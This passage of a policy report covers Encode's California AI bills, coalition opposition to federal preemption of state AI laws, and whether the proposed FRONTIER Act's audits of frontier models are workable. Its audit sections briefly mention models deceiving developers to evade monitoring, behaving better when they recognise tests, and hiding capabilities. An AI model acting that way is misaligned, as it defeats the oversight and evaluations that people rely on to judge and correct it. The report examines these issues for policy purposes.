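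The page gives no amounts or dates, so it can't show whether money influenced the change of focus. The Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) records a recommended grant of $250,000 for general support in February 2025, but that was too late to have caused the change, since Encode had already sponsored its first frontier AI bill. Earlier gifts could have contributed.

OpenAI has raised its own questions about Encode's backers. In 2025 Encode filed a brief supporting Elon Musk in his lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI responded with a subpoena, which a sheriff's deputy delivered to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, while he was having dinner at home. In Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025), OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's commercial competitors. Encode accused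 the company of intimidation, because the subpoena arrived while the two were on opposite sides of a California bill. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that relations have since improved.

### Two California bills

Both bills came from Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. In California, an outside group that co-sponsors a bill can help negotiate its text, so Encode had more influence than an ordinary supporter.

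| | Senate Bill 1047, June 2024 version | Senate Bill 53, final version |
|---|---|---|
| Co-sponsors | Encode, Economic Security California Action, Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Encode, Economic Security California Action, Secure AI Project |
| Main duty of developers | Assess the most expensive models and withhold any that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
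| Outside audits | Required from 2028 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outcome | Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 | Governor Newsom signed it in 2025 |

Senate Bill 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The definition also covered comparable threats to public safety, but not discrimination.

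The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* describes the bill's supporters as "a host of tech companies and labor organizations". Encode recruited some of the unions, along with Hollywood actors. The California Chamber of Commerce and the industry groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. KQED reported that some prominent figures in AI who had previously warned about the technology's dangers also opposed it. According to Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*, legislators amended the bill in August 2024 after the AI company Anthropic suggested changes.

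After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency rules and whistleblower protections. Wiener based Senate Bill 53 on their report. Encode (2025) announced support from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, and the AI company Elicit. The bill originally required independent audits from 2030, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* lists this among several provisions that legislators removed to satisfy opponents. Encode kept a provision it cared about that lets employees warn the state about dangerous models that a company uses only internally.

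Revanur argues that the failed bill made the later one possible, because it brought the supporters together and pushed Newsom to convene the experts. That is plausible, though she concedes that new reasoning models had already made legislators more anxious about AI. The later success is also less impressive because the audit requirement was lost.

### Where the civil rights groups were

No traditional civil rights organization co-sponsored either bill. Neither committee's summary of positions on Senate Bill 1047 lists one as a supporter or opponent, nor does Encode's announcement of Senate Bill 53's backers. Some civil rights groups may have taken positions that these short summaries omit, but such groups were clearly not at the center of either campaign.

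Discrimination was their main concern, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bills on automated decisions addressed it. Consumer Watchdog reported that legislators weakened her 2024 bill and Senate Bill 1047 at the same stage of the session. She postponed Assembly Bill 1018 on September 12, 2025, the same day the Assembly passed Senate Bill 53 by 45 to 7 (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025).

The two bills faced very different opposition because Senate Bill 53 applied to a few wealthy AI developers, while Assembly Bill 1018 covered employers, landlords, hospitals and courts across the state. That difference is a reason to doubt that catastrophic risk had displaced discrimination on the legislature's agenda. Bauer-Kahan also chaired the Assembly committee whose analysis defended the requirements of Senate Bill 1047 as "not onerous", so she evidently didn't see frontier AI rules as a threat to her own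 bills.

Civil rights groups did want outside checks on AI. In a September 2025 letter to Congress, Montoya-Boyer (2025), who leads technology policy at the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, asked for independent audits to ensure that companies adopted safeguards such as data protection. Asking for audits didn't give the two camps a common bill, because an auditor looking for racial bias in a tenant-screening program would need different skills and data from one testing whether a model can help build a weapon.

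### The 2025 moratorium

A proposal in Congress did bring them together. In May 2025 a House committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, and the full House passed it as part of a large budget bill. Senators then tied the ban to federal broadband money, so states would have had to choose between the funds and their AI laws.

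On May 19, a group of 141 organizations signed a letter against the ban, available as the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). They warned of dangers ranging from "pocketbook harms to working families" to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and acknowledged that they would probably disagree about other parts of the budget bill. The signers included Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which works on AI safety.

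The Leadership Conference organized a separate letter focused on discrimination, which 60 groups signed on June 12. The signers feared the ban would block state rules requiring tests of facial recognition, and noted that six of the seven people known to have been misidentified by such systems were Black. They also cited software that had unfairly rejected Black and Latino renters or cut disabled people off from public benefits.

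Other opponents had narrower concerns. Common Sense Media (2025), Encode and two other youth and children's groups led 77 organizations that wanted to protect state laws on children's safety. Forty state attorneys general objected, and Republican Senator Josh Hawley argued that states should be free to try different approaches, according to Tech Oversight (2025). The National Conference of State Legislatures called the ban an overreach that undermined "cooperative federalism", in a comment collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

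Read broadly, the ban could also have covered state rules on bail scores, such as Idaho's transparency law and California's Senate Bill 36. Neither the May letter nor the June letter mentions these rules. If the organizers had modeled this alliance on the bail fight, they would have had good reason to cite it.

Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn tried to save the ban with a compromise that exempted child safety laws and some general laws. The Leadership Conference opposed it, arguing that the wording was still far too broad. Blackburn then abandoned the compromise and cosponsored an amendment to remove the ban. In *Leadership Conference Urges Senators to Vote “YES” on Cantwell-Blackburn Amendment 2814*, the coalition told senators that it would record their votes on the amendment in its scorecard.

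The Senate removed the ban on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. Fewer senators supported state AI laws than voted for removal. Cruz himself voted for it after the compromise collapsed, and senators who opposed the ban on federalism grounds had not endorsed any particular rule on discrimination or catastrophic risk.

Encode later claimed to have led five open letters against the ban, together representing more than 150 organizations and 850 parents. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that a colleague runs monthly calls to coordinate hundreds of allies. She said it is "a lot easier" to unite people with different goals against a common enemy than to get them to support the same thing. The letters support her point, since they asked Congress to reject a ban but did not set out a shared plan for regulating AI.

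The alliance held together through two more attempts at preemption that year. In July, when the White House was reportedly planning to include preemption in its AI Action Plan, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) stated that there was "no acceptable version of an AI moratorium". In November, more than 250 organizations opposed adding a ban on state AI laws to a defense bill, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025).

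President Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws. Maya Wiley, president of the Leadership Conference, responded in the Lawyers' Committee's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order Seeking to Bar States*. She ruled out backing any ban on state and local rules as long as there were "no federal safeguards to speak of". Her condition left open what the coalition would do if Congress offered strong federal safeguards in exchange for a ban.

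### Who signed in both 2018 and 2025

To check how many opponents of bail scores later opposed the moratorium, the table compares the 119 names on the list of signers kept by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights with those on the two main letters of 2025. The counts are this report's own.

| | Letter of May 19, 2025 | Letter of June 12, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First signer listed | Demand Progress | The Leadership Conference |
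| Total signers | 141 | 60 |
| Signed in 2018 under the same name | 9 | 15 |
| Same, plus renamed or related bodies | 11 | 17 |
| Community bail funds | 0 | 0 |
| Encode and ARI | Both signed | Neither signed |

Six organizations signed all three documents: the Leadership Conference, the Center for Democracy & Technology, Fight for the Future, the National Action Network, the National Employment Law Project and Public Knowledge. Based on exact name matches only, 18 of the 119 groups that signed in 2018, or about 15 percent, also signed at least one of the 2025 letters. The ACLU, the NAACP and the Electronic Frontier Foundation signed in June but not in May.

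The overlap is modest, and it is larger in the letter that the Leadership Conference organized. One would expect this even if the bail fight had changed nothing. The Leadership Conference also published the 2018 statement, and a coalition with more than 200 member groups tends to collect many of the same signatures whatever the subject. The groups that signed again are mostly national organizations that work on many issues. About 20 bail funds signed in 2018, but they had little reason to take a position on AI law in general.

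Proposition 25 shows even less continuity. Of the 23 groups that signed JusticeLA's statement, only Encode signed the May letter and only Color of Change, a racial justice group, signed the June one. SEIU California, which had campaigned for Proposition 25, also signed the May letter. It and Encode had been on opposite sides of the bail vote, but they could agree about preemption because the question was new and both had state laws they wanted to protect.

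The lists show that some organizations took part in both disputes, but not that working together on bail led them to cooperate on AI. Many of them already knew each other and would have had good reasons to oppose the moratorium anyway. Better evidence would be records of how the letters were organized, or a finding that groups active on bail were more likely to sign than similar groups that weren't. Nobody appears to have collected either. Revanur credits trust built among the groups over about a year of fighting preemption, which suggests that the alliance was mostly recent.

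### Allies with separate agendas

Some observers think that groups concerned with present harms and groups concerned with catastrophic risk are still rivals. They compete for legislators' attention, and each can suspect the other of helping the industry or distracting from the real problem. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, described from the AI safety side how civil society critics had attacked proposals for extensive model testing as a way for leading AI companies to shape the rules in their favor. Leicht also thought that safety advocates' alliances hurt them, because opponents could portray unions such as SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors and backed Senate Bill 1047, as simply wanting to slow down AI to protect jobs.

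Leicht predicted that the opponents of Senate Bill 1047 would be more effective next time. Senate Bill 53 still became law, so the prediction was too pessimistic about the chances of passing a bill, but it was partly right about the bill's content, because the sponsors had to give up their audit requirement.

The civil rights groups' requests in 2026 support the idea of separate agendas. In a July letter to a commission of House Democrats, The Leadership Conference (2026) and its allies asked for four main things:

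- safeguards such as mandatory bias testing, privacy protections and strong enforcement;
- a law that would make discriminatory effects illegal even without proof of intent;
- no preemption of state laws;
- help for workers and communities hurt by AI's economic effects.

Only the third was also a main demand of the safety groups. Encode's idea of present harms has changed since it began. When Revanur described the political candidates she hoped to find, she said they should address catastrophic risk along with job losses and children's safety, but did not mention racial bias or criminal justice.

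Most of the record suggests that the two camps are allies on preemption who otherwise work on separate bills, rather than rivals. The civil rights groups don't appear to have campaigned against either California bill, and Encode has helped defend state laws on discrimination as well as its own. The alliance could break down if Congress offered one camp what it wanted in return for overriding the other's state laws.

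### Narrower preemption in 2026

Two proposals in 2026 came closer to such an offer. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have blocked state laws on developing AI models for three years but left alone laws on how people use them. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers.

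| | 2025 moratorium | Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Anthropic's leaked draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws blocked | Nearly all laws regulating AI or automated decisions | Laws on developing AI models | Laws on frontier AI |
| Federal rules offered | None | Public safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day | Outside evaluations and security rules |
| Safety advocates' main objection | States could not respond to new dangers | State rules would stop at the federal level | Government would find it hard to block a dangerous model |

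The June draft would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules that state attorneys general could enforce. It covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Trahan's office argued that such rules "can be better implemented at the federal level".

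ARI's president, Brad Carson, called the preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that state laws had set a minimum and that the bill would make it a maximum just as new dangers were appearing. ARI had already run advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought its protections for people were too weak to justify overriding the states.

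Civil rights groups had less to lose from this draft than from the moratorium, because many of the laws they cared about, such as those on automated hiring decisions, concern the use of AI. In its letter six weeks later, the Leadership Conference still asked House Democrats to exclude preemption from any AI law, so the alliance with safety groups had held on that point, at least in public. But the critics Roll Call quoted all came from safety groups, which suggests that those groups had the most at stake.

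Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version of their bill in July as the FRONTIER Act, which included licensing rules for outside evaluators. Many safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft looked weak by comparison. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the draft would let evaluators certify themselves. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer and the public.

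Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so he thought it would probably make a suspension order even harder to get. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, objected that the draft gave the government no way to tighten its rules as the technology changed.

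Hashim, who writes about AI policy, sharply criticized the draft but thought some parts of it, such as the rules on company security and on AI systems that escape their developers' control, improved on the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

Anthropic and Encode disagreed about how much power the government should have over an AI company, and whether outside evaluators who answer to no licensing body can be trusted to judge its models. Their dispute had little to do with the old division between present and future harms. Both say that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and the draft left child safety laws and various other state laws in place.

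## Required audits and tests for frontier AI models: are they ready to be required?

Anthropic and Encode disagreed about who should judge a frontier model, but requiring such judgments works only if somebody knows how to make them. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would make large AI developers hire outside auditors. The largest would also have to hire a licensed organization to assess whether they had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough. Auditors can probably already check whether a company follows its own safety rules, but nobody has shown that they can reliably tell whether those rules are good enough.

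### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The bill is a stand-alone version of one part of the pair's June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The table summarizes the three developer tiers in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Revenue and spending figures cover the previous three years, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

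| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessments |

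A company must pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds to move up a tier. A lab that had spent $5 billion but had no products for sale would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor, however dangerous its unreleased model. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods made dangerous models cheaper to train, the bill might not cover them.

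A safety framework is a company's written plan for managing catastrophic risk. It describes which capabilities the company would treat as dangerous, how it tests for them, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally.

Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident to the Commerce Department. Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control over a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, unless this happens during a test designed to provoke that behavior. If an incident puts someone at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

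Each year, an auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every audit by following it. The auditor needs technical competence but no license. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

The bill addresses weak frameworks through "independent verification organizations", which would need a license from the Commerce Department. A verifier would assess whether a very large developer's framework, management and safeguards were adequate, and would report at least every six months. The developer would have to give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, initially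 for up to 45 days.

If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, the schedule would run as follows:

- By late December 2027, the Commerce Department would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks and write the rules for licensing verifiers.
- By July 1, 2028, large developers would have to publish their frameworks and hire auditors.
- If the department licensed the first available verifier in July 2028, very large developers would have until July 2029 to hire one.

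The Commerce Department would have about six months to write rules for a new profession, while New Jersey's courts needed more than two years to introduce a bail score that scientists had already built.

### Support, status and the state laws

The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats are set to control both chambers then, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests that the change could bring a federal standard.

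There may also be a competing bill. On November 19, three other House members published an outline for AI safety legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

OpenAI, which the bill would regulate, supports the required reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Nat Purser of AVERI, the AI auditing group, had been concerned about the June draft but praised the new bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. AVERI's work gives it expertise in the subject and an interest in seeing audits become routine.

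The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 as examples of laws that the bill's preemption clause targets. The California law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's is due to take effect in January 2027.

| | FRONTIER Act | Senate Bill 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $50 million over three years, plus $1 billion in AI spending | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
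| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Outside assessment of whether safeguards are adequate | Very large developers | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to suspend a model | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk | No | No |

The two state laws rely mainly on disclosure, but Senate Bill 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. The FRONTIER Act has no such protection of its own. It would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but an employee might still stay silent for fear of losing their job. That silence would also hinder auditors, who depend partly on what staff tell them.

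### Four tests of readiness

Critics of pretrial risk assessment mandates asked for local validation, evidence that a tool improves real decisions, an agreed standard for errors, and independent checking. Each of these has a counterpart in audits of frontier AI models.

When a county adopts a risk score, its court can validate the score on its own past cases. Tests of AI models would have to be validated again for each new model, because results from the previous one may not carry over. The auditor would have to show that the tests predict what the new model will do in ordinary use.

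Models may also behave better when they recognize that they are being tested, and developers and government testers have reported that newer models show more signs of recognizing tests. Bail courts face a milder version of this problem when a tool uses interviews, because defendants can shape their answers. The PSA avoids it by using records. Auditors can partly avoid it when they examine an AI company, because they can read its logs and compare its decisions with its written rules, but it is much harder to avoid when they have to judge how a model will behave.

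Evidence that audits change companies' decisions is thin. No study appears to have compared developers that had outside audits with similar developers that did not. The most useful recent evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend.

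METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Reporting only a pass would have hidden these doubts. METR's main reason for agreeing will also weaken as models become more capable.

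METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence that outsiders with access can learn things published reports leave out, but it doesn't show that the company will act on what they find.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 14 days to tell its verifier how it planned to respond to any recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. The bill does not itself require the developer to carry out the recommendations, although the Commerce Department could write rules that did. A developer that rejected a recommendation would have to explain why in writing, and regulators would see the verifier's opinion, so refusing would probably be harder than it was for Kentucky's judges. The outcome would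 still depend on how regulators responded.

There is also no agreed standard for errors. The bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. On the simplest reading, a model passes if

benefits > probability of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe

Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits over a year, and the catastrophe in question would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the yearly chance of that catastrophe is below 2 percent. One verifier could reasonably estimate 1 percent and approve it, while another could reasonably estimate 3 percent and reject it. The formula also treats a small chance of an enormous loss like a guaranteed moderate loss, which many people would reject. As with the cutoff for a "high-risk" defendant, research can help people decide how much risk to accept, but they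 still have to make that judgment themselves.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, because the rules can then keep up with the technology. That is a good argument against having Congress choose the tests. But developers would choose among verifiers that each propose their own methods, so they might look for the most lenient one.

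To prevent this, the bill requires the Commerce Department to revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards. But the department would then need its own reliable way to judge safeguards. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. That may persuade more organizations to apply, but it removes one reason for them to be careful.

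The bill is strongest on independent checking. It would replace the access that companies now grant voluntarily with a legal right to unredacted information, and it would let the Commerce Department order another assessment to check a verifier's findings. The mandate itself would therefore help provide the independent checking that critics of bail scores wanted to see before a mandate.

Some kinds of frontier audit are therefore more mature than others. Companies can already publish frameworks and report incidents, and auditors can check many of the companies' promises against their records. Assessments of whether a powerful model is safe enough have much weaker support. They could still be useful as expert opinions with their uncertainties stated, but a law should not treat them as validated measurements.

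### Where the comparison with bail fails

A person wrongly labeled high risk by a bail score may lose their liberty because of what similar people did. A developer that fails a frontier audit may lose time and money. The auditor can examine that developer's own conduct instead of relying on a group average, so the civil rights objections about arrest data and unequal error rates have no close equivalent here. Frontier audits have a different fairness problem because the company can influence the test. It pays the reviewer, controls much of the evidence and can train its next model with the test in mind.

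Courts can also check bail predictions against what happened to thousands of released defendants. A catastrophe forecast has almost no such record.

In the earlier example, a verifier would need a record of about 150 model-years without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident, from experience alone, that the yearly chance of one is below 2 percent. That figure solves 0.98ⁿ = 0.05, where n is the number of model-years and a model-year is one comparable model in use for one year. Developers replace their models long before such a record could build up, and a new model may not be comparable with the old one.

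Verifiers can draw on more than experience. If a model repeatedly fails at the steps needed to build a weapon, that is evidence it can't help much, provided it isn't hiding its ability. Minor incidents can also show whether safeguards work, but a long series of small failures that staff caught doesn't show how often they would miss a large one.

Pretrial risk assessment and AI testing share one gap in their data, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant or a withheld model would have done if released. An evaluator that blocks a model can therefore never prove that it prevented a disaster, while critics can point to the lost benefits.

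Delay also carries different risks for bail and AI. When a legislature delays a bail score, people remain in jail under money bail, a familiar harm that the legislature can reduce in other ways, as Illinois did. Congress might do no harm by delaying frontier AI rules, or it might allow a disaster that no later law can undo. AI rules also go out of date faster, so a three-year pilot may produce good evidence about models that nobody uses anymore.

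### The argument against waiting for evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues against waiting for strong evidence before regulating AI. AI companies hold much of the information that would reveal a danger, and they may have reasons not to look for dangers or publish what they find. If legislators demand proof of harm before they require disclosure, the proof may never appear. The paper compares such demands to the calls for more research that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to delay regulation. It recommends starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements for documentation and incident reports.

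*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Governor Newsom convened after his veto, similarly argues that policymakers can act on modeling, simulations and the history of other technologies, as well as on harm that has already occurred. It supports transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, including legal protection for outside researchers. It does not endorse a particular bill or find that every required evaluation would work.

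This argument is stronger for frontier AI than it would have been for bail. Courts and police already kept the records researchers needed to test a bail score, and Dane County ran its trial without a mandate. AI companies have allowed some outside reviews, as Anthropic did with METR, but they can refuse access or limit what reviewers publish. A legislature that waited for frontier audits to pass all four tests might wait indefinitely, because reviewers can't validate their methods without access.

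But the argument supports requiring companies to disclose information more than it supports requiring them to obey a verdict. Required incident reports are useful even if nobody knows how to combine them into a single risk estimate, whereas a required safety certificate based on a poor method can mislead the public and the company's own managers. It may be worse than no certificate if it leads the company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

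### Two laws that ran ahead of their rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set August 2026 as the start date for most duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, credit and policing. Companies were to show compliance mainly by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies fell behind schedule in writing them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the duties begin only after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available. Under the proposal, the duties would still begin by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and by August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The EU has since postponed the duties.

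The act's separate duties for general-purpose models began on time in August 2025. They rely heavily on documentation and, for the most capable models, risk assessment. A voluntary code explains how developers can comply. The contrast suggests that legislators can require disclosure sooner than compliance with detailed technical standards, but this is only one comparison, and far fewer companies make general-purpose models than make or use high-risk systems.

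Colorado's 2024 law required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators moved its start date from February to June 2026 and then replaced the law. Businesses had complained that its duties were vague and costly, and the governor who signed it had asked for changes from the beginning. The law might have met the same resistance even with perfect standards, so Colorado is weaker evidence than the EU that missing standards cause delays.

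Neither law concerned frontier audits in the FRONTIER Act's sense, but both show that a firm deadline doesn't guarantee that standards will be ready. Congress kept its deadline for PATTERN, the federal prison tool, but reviewers found the errors in its data only after staff had begun using it. A legislature that sets a date before the method exists may have to choose between missing the date and using a poor method.

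### Ways to phase in a requirement

The table lists five ways legislators can require some things immediately and others later. The last column is an inference about what each might have changed in the bail and prison cases.

| Approach | For frontier AI | In the earlier cases |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure first | Require frameworks and incident reports before any verdict on safety | Californians could have examined each tool's weights and validation data before courts had to use it |
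| Pilot | Have several verifiers assess the same model separately | Kentucky could have begun in some counties and measured how many more people went home |
| Readiness trigger | Start a duty only when the method passes a stated test | Pennsylvania's commission could have dropped its tool instead of weakening it |
| Review date | Make Congress renew or revise the duty after a few years | Kentucky's legislators would have had to consider why the rise in release was fading |
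| Fallback rule | State what applies if the method isn't ready | Federal prisoners could have earned credits at a single rate while outsiders checked PATTERN |

Disclosure would probably not have saved Senate Bill 10, because many of its critics objected to more than secrecy. Disclosure has a clearer benefit in frontier AI, because outsiders can't evaluate safeguards that companies keep secret.

A fairly quick pilot could have three qualified teams assess the same model. If they reached very different conclusions, regulators would know that a required verdict depended mostly on who gave it. Agreement would meet a minimum test of reliability, but it would not prove the teams right, since all three could make the same mistake. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order repeat assessments, which it could use to run such comparisons, but the bill does not require any before the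 duty begins.

Under the bill's readiness trigger, very large developers do not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Commerce Department licenses the first one with room for a client. This is better than a fixed date, but it depends only on whether a verifier is available, not on whether verification works. One small organization with room for a single client could start the one-year period for every very large developer.

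Before issuing a license, the department would have to find that every part of an applicant's plan was adequate to "ensure" that the models the applicant assessed had acceptable safeguards. If the department read this test strictly, perhaps no applicant could qualify. A looser reading would let the system begin, but a license would then be little evidence that the methods were reliable.

The bill would have GAO report every year on how many verifiers there were, whether they could meet demand, and how independent they were from the AI industry. It would not require GAO to study whether different verifiers agreed, whether developers followed their advice, or whether their warnings came true. Kentucky's experience suggests that the question of whether developers follow the advice deserves particular attention.

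The largest gap is that the bill could block state rules before the federal duties that replace them begin. The clause blocking state rules on frontier auditing and incident reporting has no delayed start date, so it would apparently apply as soon as the bill became law. But the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up its system for receiving incident reports, and the duty to hire a verifier would not begin until the department issued the first license. If it never issued one, no federal verifier would assess the largest developers' safeguards, and states could not require their own assessments. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state rule in force until the federal duty that replaces it begins.
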